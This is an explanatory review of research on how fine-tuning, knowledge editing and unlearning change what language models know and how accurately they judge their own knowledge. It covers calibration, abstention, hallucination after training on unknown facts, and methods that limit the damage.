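# Keeping a model's self-knowledge accurate after its knowledge is edited or updated

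## What a model's self-knowledge is and how an update can spoil it

A large language model answers factual questions from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. It can also estimate, to some extent, which facts it has. It gives some answers a higher probability than others, outputs "I don't know" for certain questions, and can give a rough end date for its training data. These estimates are the model's self-knowledge. People and software use them to decide which answers to trust and when to look something up. Developers keep updating models, which here means changing the weights to add, replace or remove facts. These updates can also disturb the model's estimates of which facts it has.

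In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, about an event that happened after its training data ended. The question was whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025, and the answer is Pope Francis. The model correctly replied that it had no information about such an announcement and requested more context. The researchers then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) on invented records unrelated to the event. One fine-tuned version answered that it was the death of a 14-year-old boy, and another named Ringo Starr. The fine-tuning had added no information about the event, but these versions no longer acknowledged that they lacked it.

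### Confidence, abstention and statements about oneself

Confidence is the probability a model gives its answer, and there are two common ways to measure it. A model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every candidate token, so a researcher can read off the probability of the letter it picks in a multiple-choice test, or multiply the token probabilities along a longer answer. The researcher can also ask the model how sure it is and use its reply, such as "I am 80% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and that most users see only what the model writes. Researchers therefore have to specify which kind of confidence they mean. Some use neither measure and instead train a probe, a small classifier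 that predicts a property such as "knows the answer" from the model's internal activations.

Abstention means declining to answer, and it can be hard to count. Shen and colleagues searched replies for stock phrases of ignorance and also had people judge whether each reply properly admitted a lack of knowledge. For one fine-tuned model, the phrase search found abstentions in about 6% of replies and the human judges found them in 21%, because a model can admit ignorance in words that are not on the list. Researchers who count abstentions on unanswerable questions also need to count them on answerable ones, since otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

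A model can also make statements about itself, and the most useful are about its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on false accounts of events after its cutoff, then asked open-ended questions about those events. The original model declined to answer about half the time, giving its cutoff as the reason, while the fine-tuned model did so 20% of the time. Such a refusal is also an abstention, so the categories overlap, but it includes a claim about the model that one can check against how the model was trained.

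### The early evidence

Much of the later work builds on a 2022 paper by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They first gave lettered multiple-choice questions to language models of up to 52 billion parameters (weights). The larger models' probabilities matched their accuracy well, except when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. They then turned to something closer to self-knowledge, the probability that the model knows the answer before anyone has proposed one, which they called P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and marked them. If 20 were right, the target was two thirds. They then trained the model, with an extra output attached, to predict this share from the question alone.

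This worked on new trivia questions. The largest model's P(IK) closely matched its real success rate. In about 86% of comparisons, P(IK) was higher for a question the model usually got right than for one it usually got wrong, where guessing would give 50%. Results on other tasks were mixed. The same model, trained only on trivia, ranked arithmetic problems very well, but when the task was to supply the last word of a passage, it ranked only 61% of pairs correctly and gave nearly everything a low P(IK).

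P(IK) might reflect only how hard a question is in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two models of the same size with different training data and looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model gave a higher P(IK) to the questions that it alone could answer, but only by about six percentage points. The estimate therefore contains some information about the particular model, but not much. This matters for updates because an estimate that mostly tracks general difficulty is unlikely to change much when a model learns one obscure fact.

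A year later, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used "self-knowledge" to mean recognising questions that have no settled answer, such as whether humans are alone in the universe. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, had an F1 score of 75.47% on a sample of only 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 84.93%. F1 rewards a model for catching the unanswerable questions and penalises false alarms. Because these questions stay unanswerable whatever a model learns, they can reveal that an update has damaged the habit of abstaining, but not whether the model's estimate of what it knows has followed a change in its knowledge.

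### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Discrimination is how well that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of how high it is overall. An update can damage either, and each kind of damage needs a different remedy. A hypothetical example involves a model that answers 200 questions, 100 with high confidence and 100 with lower confidence, and two updates, A and B.

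| | High group: confidence | High group: right | Low group: confidence | Low group: right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.90 | 90 | 0.60 | 60 | 0 | 0.70 |
| After update A | 0.99 | 90 | 0.80 | 60 | 0.145 | 0.70 |
| After update B | 0.90 | 75 | 0.60 | 75 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share right in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

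ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Both gaps are zero before the update. After update A they are 0.09 and 0.20, which average to 0.145. After update B both are 0.15. Accuracy is 75% in every row, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice that the gaps had changed.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Before the update there are 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones, which makes 7,500 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 3,600 of them, and 3,300 are ties, so AUROC is (3,600 + 1,650) ÷ 7,500 = 0.70. Update A changes none of this, because the high group still has higher confidence than the low group. After update B the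 two groups are equally accurate, so AUROC falls to 0.50, the level expected by chance.

Update A is easy to repair by mapping 0.99 back to 0.90 and 0.80 back to 0.60, which makes the model's confidence as accurate as it was before. A similar repair has worked on real models. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human preference ratings looked badly miscalibrated, but that a single adjustment of "temperature", which flattens all the output probabilities together, largely fixed the problem on three different tests.

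No similar correction helps with update B. Lowering 0.90 to 0.75 and raising 0.60 to 0.75 brings ECE to zero, but every answer then has the same confidence, so nobody can tell which to check. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the general rule that any rescaling that keeps the order of the answers leaves AUROC unchanged. In Grimbly's data, seven models answered multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. Rescaling lowered their ECE, but the share of questions they could answer without exceeding their English error rate stayed at 7.6%.

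The difference matters once a system acts on the model's confidence. Suppose the system shows users every answer with confidence above 0.7 and sends the rest to a person. Before the update, it shows 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. After update A, both groups score above 0.7, so it shows all 200 answers, 50 of them wrong. After update B, it shows 100 answers, 25 of them wrong. In both cases the threshold is stale, meaning it was fitted to an earlier version of the model and left unchanged. Prediction sets, which list several candidate answers instead of one, can go stale in the same way. Refitting the threshold on fresh questions brings the errors after update A back to 10 in 100, but no threshold can do this after update B.

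ECE also has no sign, so it can't distinguish a model that is too sure from one that is not sure enough. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, therefore add a signed version, confidence minus accuracy. In the example, this gives +0.145 after update A, which indicates overconfidence, but exactly zero after update B, where too much confidence in one group cancels too little in the other. Signals with similarly low ECEs can differ greatly in usefulness. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ECEs of about 0.04 for stated confidence, for a signal from the model's internals and for agreement among repeated answers, with no reliable difference between them. Yet agreement among answers separated more accurate from less accurate groups more than twice as well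 as stated confidence did. The ECE comparison pools somewhat different sets of questions, but the result, like update B, shows that ECE alone is not enough to establish that self-knowledge survived.

Many developers publish neither number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They call the review an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. If they are right, outsiders mostly have no baseline for judging whether a new release's calibration has got worse.

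### How developers change what a model knows

The simplest method is fine-tuning. A developer shows the model examples and gradually adjusts its weights to make the desired text more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, which takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed freezing a weight matrix W and adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA and training changes only B and A. On GPT-3 this cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model, and a developer can subtract BA later to get that model back. LoRA is now the standard way to fine-tune large models, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026). *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites experiments in which LoRA shifted a model's output probabilities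 less than full fine-tuning did and caused less forgetting. That advantage may not extend to self-knowledge, since the version that named Ringo Starr was the LoRA one.

Locate-and-edit methods target a single fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran the model normally, ran it again with noise over the words "Space Needle" so that it lost the answer, and then restored internal activations one at a time to see which brought "Seattle" back. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network mattered most, at the last token of the subject's name. Their method, ROME, treats one such layer as a lookup table in which the subject supplies a key and the layer returns a value. It searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" instead, then changes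 the layer's matrix so the old key returns the new value, while disturbing other entries as little as possible.

ROME breaks down when applied thousands of times in a row. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced its successor, MEMIT, which solves for many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. After 10,000 edits to the model GPT-J, it produced the new answer for 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of paraphrases, while accuracy on untouched facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. Edits are usually tested on whether the model gives the new answer, whether it also does so for paraphrases, whether other facts are unaffected, and whether the model still writes fluent text. None of these tests measures whether the model's confidence in the new fact is sensible, and the search for the new value only tries to make the new answer probable.

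Training on synthetic documents presents a fact as part of a world in which it is true. Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim holds, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. They had another model turn this description into news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model then used the claim in loosely related tasks and mostly defended it when challenged, except where it contradicted basic knowledge of the world. A locate-and-edit method applied to the same claims did poorly, often teaching the model one aspect of the claim but leaving its related knowledge unchanged.

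Unlearning, by contrast, removes knowledge. A developer chooses facts to remove, such as private details or hazardous instructions, and trains the model until it no longer produces them. This usually means making the original answers less probable while continuing to train on material the model should keep, though some methods train it to give a refusal or a harmless substitute instead. Researchers often test unlearning on facts about invented people, because they then know exactly where the model learned them. A model with accurate self-knowledge should say that it doesn't know a fact it has really lost, but making the right answer less probable doesn't by itself teach it to do that.

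Finally, one can leave the weights alone and put the fact in the prompt. This is not strictly an update, but researchers often compare it with the methods above, and it can show good behaviour, in which the model's estimate of what it knows changes along with what it knows. Kadavath and colleagues asked their largest model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and its estimated probability of knowing the answer, P(IK), was 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although the model had not been trained for this situation. The effect of a prompt can be shallow, however. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models that held a false claim only because of a prompt often gave it up when challenged.

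### How knowledge and estimate come apart

When a model's weights change, its estimate of what it knows may not change to match, as in update B, where the confidences stay the same while the knowledge changes. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in seven open models in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*. They asked each model whether it could answer a question correctly, took the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as its confidence, fine-tuned it on factual answers, and asked again. Accuracy rose in all seven models, and AUROC fell in six. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose by 12 points while AUROC dropped from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance. The other five falls were much smaller, between 0.016 and 0.042, and two of the models had started barely above chance, so the count of six overstates the effect.

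Fu and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge changed but their estimates of what they knew did not keep up. This fits the models that said they couldn't answer questions they now got right. It fits the larger Qwen models less well, since they shifted towards claiming to know answers they did not have. In their case, fine-tuning may have changed the estimates too. AUROC alone can't distinguish these cases.

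Some evidence suggests why the two can separate. When Fu and colleagues repeated the noise-and-restore experiment on the yes/no judgement, the signal peaked about two thirds of the way through the network, well after the middle layers that ROME edits. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Lindsey and colleagues that the mechanism for "do I know this entity?" seems to operate separately from the ones that retrieve facts about it. If so, editing the mechanisms that retrieve a fact won't necessarily change the model's judgement of whether it knows that fact.

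The estimate can also change while the knowledge stays the same, as in update A and in the question about Kevin Farrell. The original model knew nothing about the announcement and the fine-tuned models had learned nothing about it, so abstaining was still correct, but fine-tuning had removed that behavior. In this case the developer wants to restore the old estimate. If the model has learned new facts, however, the old estimate would make it abstain on questions it can now answer, so the developer needs a new one fitted to its current knowledge. One round of fine-tuning can create both needs, on different questions.

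## Fine-tuning on unknown facts and errors about known ones

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it less accurate about facts it already knew. Several researchers suspected this before anyone measured it carefully, reasoning that a model trained to output answers it has no basis for might learn to make answers up in general. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* Much of the later work copies their design.

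### Grading what the model knows

To test whether the model already knew a fact, Gekhman and colleagues used short questions built from the Wikidata database, such as "Where is Paris located?" A model's answer can change with the wording of the prompt, so they asked each question in ten different prompts, each beginning with four solved questions of the same kind. For every prompt they collected one greedy answer, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, in which it picks tokens partly at random. They then graded the model's knowledge of each fact by which of the 170 answers were correct.

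| Grade | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of training questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All right | Any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Some right | Any result | 25% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | None right | At least one right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
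| Unknown | None right | None right | 34% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The grades are approximate because an answer counted as right only if it matched the stored one exactly. In a sample of 100 answers marked wrong, 10 were paraphrases or named a larger or smaller place or category than the stored answer. The "unknown" grade was reliable, though, since the model never got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right after fine-tuning, whatever it was trained on. Another method used a form of the model's self-knowledge, showing it the correct answer and measuring the probability it gave to "true". This method identified unknown facts less well than repeated sampling did.

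### What happened as the model learned

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 questions each, varying the share of unknown facts from none to all while keeping the mix of question types the same. They fine-tuned the model on each set for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point it reproduced every training answer.

They measured accuracy on separate test questions and treated a drop in accuracy as a rise in hallucination, which here means wrong answers about facts the model knew before. This works because the training and test questions had no people, places or other entities in common. Fine-tuning could not teach the model the test facts it lacked, so it got those wrong under every training set. If one fine-tuned model scored lower than another, almost all of the difference had to come from facts the original model knew.

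The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of development questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known training examples but only a few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown facts did almost no harm, since a model trained without them scored about the same. After 50 epochs, the model trained without them was clearly more accurate, by a margin that grew with the share of unknown facts in the original set. Long training alone did not cause this gap, since the models trained without unknown facts lost very little accuracy between their peak and the fiftieth epoch.

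Training sets made up of a single grade show the damage most clearly.

| Facts in the training set | All test questions: stopped early | All test questions: 50 epochs | Highly known test questions: stopped early | Highly known test questions: 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
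| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts alone, the model missed 44% of the questions it had originally answered correctly under all ten prompts. Training on weakly known facts caused similar but smaller losses. Training worked best on facts the model got right only some of the time, rather than on those it knew best.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a linear model, fitted to the accuracy after every epoch on every mixture:

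accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

For a training set that is half known and half unknown examples, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 40.6% (36.9 + 3.65) once the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. Once it has learned the unknown ones too, predicted accuracy falls by 4.15 points to 36.4%. Measured accuracy for this mixture was 43.0% at the best stopping point and 38.8% after 50 epochs. The formula predicts the size of the fall almost exactly, but both of its accuracy predictions are about 2.4 points too low.

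Accuracy also fell on seven types of question that never appeared in training, such as who founded an organisation. The drop was up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the trained types. Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence for the suspected habit of answering without a basis. When they replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", accuracy no longer fell on the questions the model still chose to answer.

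### Wrong answers and wrong estimates

Gekhman and colleagues measured the model's accuracy after fine-tuning but not its confidence, so their results cannot show whether its estimate of what it knows fell along with its knowledge.

The experiment does show that a record of the model's knowledge can become wrong about facts that were not part of the update. If a developer had recorded before the update that the model was right about 95% of the time on highly known questions, and kept using that figure, it would be about 40 percentage points too high after 50 epochs of training on unknown facts.

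Fine-tuning can make the grades themselves out of date. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) graded about 169,000 facts for the open model Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned it with LoRA on only the maybe-known ones, and graded everything again. Of 34,426 highly known facts, 21% had dropped to a lower grade. Some of that is noise, because regrading the unchanged model also lowered the grades of about 9% of highly known facts. But none of those fell below "maybe known", whereas 3,192 did after fine-tuning. Many facts also moved up, including 2,459 that had been unknown. For a second model, LLaMA3-8B, only 381 highly known facts fell below "maybe known", so the size of the loss varies a lot between models.

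Li and colleagues used the new grades to choose data for a second round of training, but this raised Qwen2's test accuracy only from 32.98% to 33.80%. The regrading is the more useful result because it suggests that a developer who filters training data by what the model knows needs to recheck what it knows after each round.

### Why similar names matter

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B. They used only highly known and unknown facts, 8,000 of each. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 93% accuracy on highly known questions outside the training set, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts, it stayed at about 96%. The two larger models finished 11 to 12 points below the same models trained only on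 known facts. The original result was therefore not specific to PaLM.

They then compared three possible causes. The model might be learning to answer whether or not it knows the answer. It might be running out of capacity, so that new facts replace old ones. Or learning a fact about one thing might disturb the model's internal representation of similar things.

To separate these, Kaplan and colleagues taught the smallest model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names spliced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every new fact in both cases. With a million facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 38 to 39 points with the realistic names and by about 4 points with the random identifiers.

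With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 10.3 points for realistic names, 7.2 with one part of the name replaced by random characters, 3.8 with two parts replaced, and 2.1 for random identifiers. The more similarly the model represented a kind of name and real cities before fine-tuning, the larger the loss.

This is strong evidence against a shortage of room, because a million facts about random identifiers should also take up space. It is weaker evidence against a learned habit of giving baseless answers. Kaplan and colleagues argue that both kinds of name trained this habit equally, so it should have done equal damage. But the model could have learned a narrower habit, such as naming any country when it sees something that looks like a place name. Milan would trigger that habit in a model trained on realistic names, but not in one trained on random identifiers.

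Their own explanation treats the model as a lookup table, much as the editing method ROME does. Each subject has a key, which is a vector (a list of numbers) inside the model, and each possible answer has an output vector. One training step on a new fact changes the score of answer *y* for an old subject by approximately

η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, u_a is the output vector for the new fact's answer, and ū is the average output vector weighted by the model's current predictions. The angle brackets denote dot products, which are large when two vectors point the same way. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the keys for Bergadena and Milan are similar. The side effect is smaller for a random identifier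 because the overlap is smaller.

These small changes add up over thousands of new facts, and the model loses an old fact when another answer becomes more probable than the right one. Facts whose right answer was only slightly more probable than the alternatives should be lost first. That fits the data for the smallest model, where accuracy after fine-tuning was down about 21 points on maybe-known facts and about 13 on highly known facts. It also suggests that confidence measured before an update can still help predict which facts the model kept, even if the overall confidence level is now wrong.

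The formula is a simplification because it assumes that the keys stay fixed during fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues found that the keys do move, more than twice as far with realistic names as with random identifiers. They offer the formula as a way to predict which facts fine-tuning will damage more, but not by how much.

### Why similar questions matter

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, varied the kind of question instead. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university subject and university. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the biographies of 2,000 of them, to control exactly which facts it had learned. They used half of those biographies as known facts for fine-tuning and the other half for test questions. The unknown facts came from the remaining 1,000 people.

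The comparison model trained for three epochs on known facts of all four types. The researchers then replaced one type, such as birth years, entirely with facts about unknown people. On average, test accuracy on the replaced type fell from 54% to 25%. Accuracy on the other three types fell by only about 1.5 points, though training on known facts of those types probably limited this drop. On a separate set of real-world questions, accuracy fell from 19.9% to an average of 16.4%.

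A small number of unknown facts could greatly reduce accuracy if the training set contained no known facts of the same type. When Dang and colleagues mixed unknown birth years with known ones, accuracy declined gradually until the unknown ones dominated, but without the known ones it fell sharply even with few unknown facts. The same happened with real questions. This is a problem for the linear model, in which every unknown fact reduces accuracy by the same amount and only the overall share matters. Gekhman and colleagues could not have seen the difference, because they spread the unknown facts evenly across question types.

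The results also conflict on early stopping. Three epochs caused severe damage here, although Dang and colleagues describe 20 epochs as the setting in which the model learns most of the unknown facts. This suggests some of the damage occurred before the model had learned them, whereas in the earlier experiments it occurred mostly as the model learned them. Stopping early is therefore less reliable when a whole category of the new data is unfamiliar, as a company's internal product codes might be.

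Dang and colleagues trace the errors to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier word influences the next one. As the share of unknown facts rose, the model gave less weight to the person's name when it began its answer, and accuracy fell too. They then added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to those of the model before fine-tuning, which reduced the errors on the affected type and on the real-world questions. But lost attention to names can't be the whole explanation, because on the real-world questions attention to the name fell even further under the penalty while accuracy improved.

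They also studied how the damage spreads, using questions that required some reasoning. They trained the model on one type of question about unknown people, then tested it on reworded versions about people it knew.

| Test question compared with the training question | Shared words | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 100% | 25.6 |
| Same meaning, similar wording | 97% | 18.8 |
| Different meaning, similar wording | 89% | 16.6 |
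| Same meaning, different wording | 62% | 6.7 |
| Different meaning, different wording | 52% | 5.9 |

The harm depended far more on a question's wording than on its meaning. On average, training on a question such as "who died first?" harmed answers to similarly worded questions with a different meaning, such as "who died later?", more than answers to paraphrases in very different words.

In the place-name experiment, Kaplan and colleagues found more damage when the new and old facts had similar subjects, while Dang and colleagues found more when the questions were similar. These findings may be compatible, because each group varied one kind of similarity and held the other roughly constant. The place-name experiment used a single question throughout, and the invented people in the other experiment all had names of the same style. Both results would follow if new facts interfere with old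 ones whenever the whole input, subject and question together, looks similar. Neither group tested this explanation directly, and it only partly accounts for the damage to the seven untrained question types in the original experiment.

Dang and colleagues also found the effect in continued pre-training, where the model trains on running text instead of separate questions and answers. The damage was mild at first, with 56.0% accuracy on known birth years when the text included unknown ones, against 65.5% for the comparison model. It became severe when they cut the batch size (the number of examples per weight adjustment) from 16 to 1, with 1.9% accuracy against 41.9%. Shorter text segments and ten times as much data had similar effects. All three changes increase the number of weight adjustments, so the researchers conclude that the number of adjustments is probably what matters. However,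 the comparison model also got much worse with the smaller batch, so the smaller batch did more than increase interference. More adjustments also give the model more chance to learn the unknown facts, and this learning may be the real cause.

### Lost facts or lost access

A model may answer wrongly because the fact is gone from its weights, or because it fails to retrieve a fact that is still there. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, looked for evidence of retrieval failure. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B for up to 50 epochs on seven data mixtures, ranging from no unknown facts to only unknown facts. They then examined the middle layer of each model with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into tens of thousands of features, some of which match recognisable topics such as places.

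The researchers identified features that steadily strengthened or weakened as the share of unknown facts in the training data rose. In the models trained only on unknown facts, they then strengthened or weakened one feature at a time while the model answered, without changing any weights. In Llama, adjusting the best single feature raised accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%, about two fifths of the way to the 33.3% scored by the version trained only on known facts. The recovered fraction was similar in Mistral and about one fifth in Gemma. Adjusting features that had not changed with the share of unknown facts mostly lowered accuracy. Of the questions corrected by adjusting the main features tested, the model trained only on known facts had also answered 72% to 87% correctly.

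Dimakopoulos and colleagues conclude that part of the loss is disrupted access to facts the model still has. The result supports this, since changing one feature cannot put hundreds of missing facts back. But many of the recovered answers were names of countries, and the original Llama had answered 87% of the country-of-origin questions correctly under at least one prompt. A high match between recovered answers and facts it had known is therefore less surprising for those questions. The adjustments were also two to four times as large as the shift caused by fine-tuning, and they improved the answers without returning the model to its earlier state. The researchers say they have not shown that the forgetting happens through these features.

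An experiment by Dang and colleagues supports this. They trained a model on unknown facts of every type, then finished with a small number of known ones. When the known facts made up 20% of the training data, accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in at random worked less well. The late examples also helped with types of fact not among them, which suggests that they restored a general ability to retrieve facts. Kaplan and colleagues describe the loss as forgetting but accept that some of it may be failed recall. The difference between forgetting and failed recall matters for self-knowledge, because a probe that detects stored facts could classify a question as known when the model can no longer answer it.

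### Limiting the damage

The simplest protection is to filter out unknown facts. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model already knew. *PRISM* (2026) describes a later method, NOVA, which filters training examples by how familiar they are to the model. However, training only on known facts can make a model overconfident. Filtering also doesn't help a developer who wants to add new facts, and neither does stopping training early, because the model has learned few of them by then.

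Kaplan and colleagues compared methods that might allow both. The one they prefer, self-distillation, first trains the model on known facts for one epoch and saves a frozen copy. For the rest of training, it penalises the model when its output probabilities differ from the copy's. The results below are for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Accuracy on known facts outside the training set | Unknown facts learned |
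|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Updating attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| LoRA, best setting | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Penalising changes to important weights | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

LoRA helped only a little. Updating only the attention layers protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, which suits a developer who wants to change only the style or format of the model's answers. Self-distillation was the only method that let the model keep most of the old facts and learn most of the new ones.

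The benefit is less certain on ordinary training data. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 15,000 general instructions and tested it on 229 factual questions. Ordinary fine-tuning finished 7.4 points below the best score in any run, and self-distillation finished 1.7 points below it. But ordinary fine-tuning scored only 2.6 points, or about six questions, lower than the model did before training.

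Self-distillation might also protect the model's confidence, because it acts on the output probabilities. But it could make the model underconfident about facts it has just learned, because the penalty also covers the unknown training examples. On those, it pulls the model towards the probabilities of a copy that did not know the answers. Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, so their results don't show which happens.

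## The loss of "I don't know" after learning new records

Gekhman and colleagues counted new mistakes on questions the model could once answer, but fine-tuning also affects questions it never could. Before an update, a chat model declines many of these, as Llama3-8B-Instruct did with the question about Kevin Farrell's announcement. Shen and colleagues measured how often models still decline such questions after learning something unrelated.

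The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of new facts. The first, PISTOL, has 400 questions about 20 invented contracts between companies with names like Wnzatj SAS. The second, TOFU, has 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. The third covers news from January to June 2025, after both models' training data ended. Each fine-tuned model then answered 187 questions about things that do not exist, such as "Describe the rules of the imaginary sport ftszeqohwq." Twenty people helped judge the replies. A reply counted as an abstention only if it clearly admitted that the model didn't know and referred to what the question was about, so a bare "I don't know" was not enough.

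Every method taught the models the new facts almost perfectly, but the share of replies that were abstentions varied widely:

| Training method | Llama: contracts | Llama: authors | Llama: news | Qwen: contracts | Qwen: authors | Qwen: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0% | 12.7% | 0% | 4.7% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Penalising changes to important weights | 1.6% | 6.8% | 0% | 7.9% | 14.7% | 3.7% |
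| CLoRA | 4.7% | 16.2% | 0% | 20.9% | 24.6% | 26.7% |
| R-tuning | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0% | 5.2% | 18.9% | 6.8% |
| Experience replay | 80.6% | 48.7% | 65.4% | 63.9% | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| SEAT | 95.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 100% | 99.4% | 100% |

After full fine-tuning, neither model abstained on a single question. LoRA and a penalty on changing important weights, which is meant to prevent forgetting, did little better. CLoRA, a version of LoRA that limits changes to the model's existing outputs, helped somewhat on Qwen. R-tuning adds an expression of uncertainty after answers the model did not know. It scored low, possibly partly because a guess followed by an expression of doubt did not count as an abstention.

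Experience replay mixes in questions the model has never seen as examples of when to abstain, and it preserved much of the model's tendency to do so. SEAT (Sparse Entity-Aware Tuning), the researchers' own method, preserved nearly all of it without such examples. The weight penalty and replay both had data on unseen questions, so SEAT's better result did not come from having more information.

Many of the test questions contain words such as "imaginary" or "mythical" that reveal there is no answer, which makes the zeros more surprising and SEAT's scores less impressive. Shen and colleagues therefore also asked the models trained on contracts about the invented authors, and the models trained on the invented authors about contracts. SEAT models abstained on 91% to 96% of these questions, while the other methods did worse than on the questions with cues. However, the judges could be generous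 in what they counted as an abstention. When asked who would decide the shipping method under a contract it had never seen, one SEAT model listed the usual business arrangements, and the judges counted this as abstaining.

A method could also score well by making the model refuse everything. SEAT models still answered 99% of well-known factual questions correctly, but these were easy questions, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. TriviaQA, a harder trivia test, gives better evidence. Llama's accuracy on it rose from 51.0% to 57.6% after SEAT training on the contracts, which would be unlikely if the model were refusing many questions it could answer.

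### How a model recognises a familiar name

The signals that determine whether a model answers at all may partly explain why learning about contracts makes it invent the rules of a sport. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for these signals in Google's Gemma 2 models, using films, songs, cities and basketball players. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations into features, and compared which features were active at the end of known and unknown names.

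A few features in the middle layers separated the two groups across all four entity types. One was active for known names, such as the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for unknown ones, such as "20 Angry Men".

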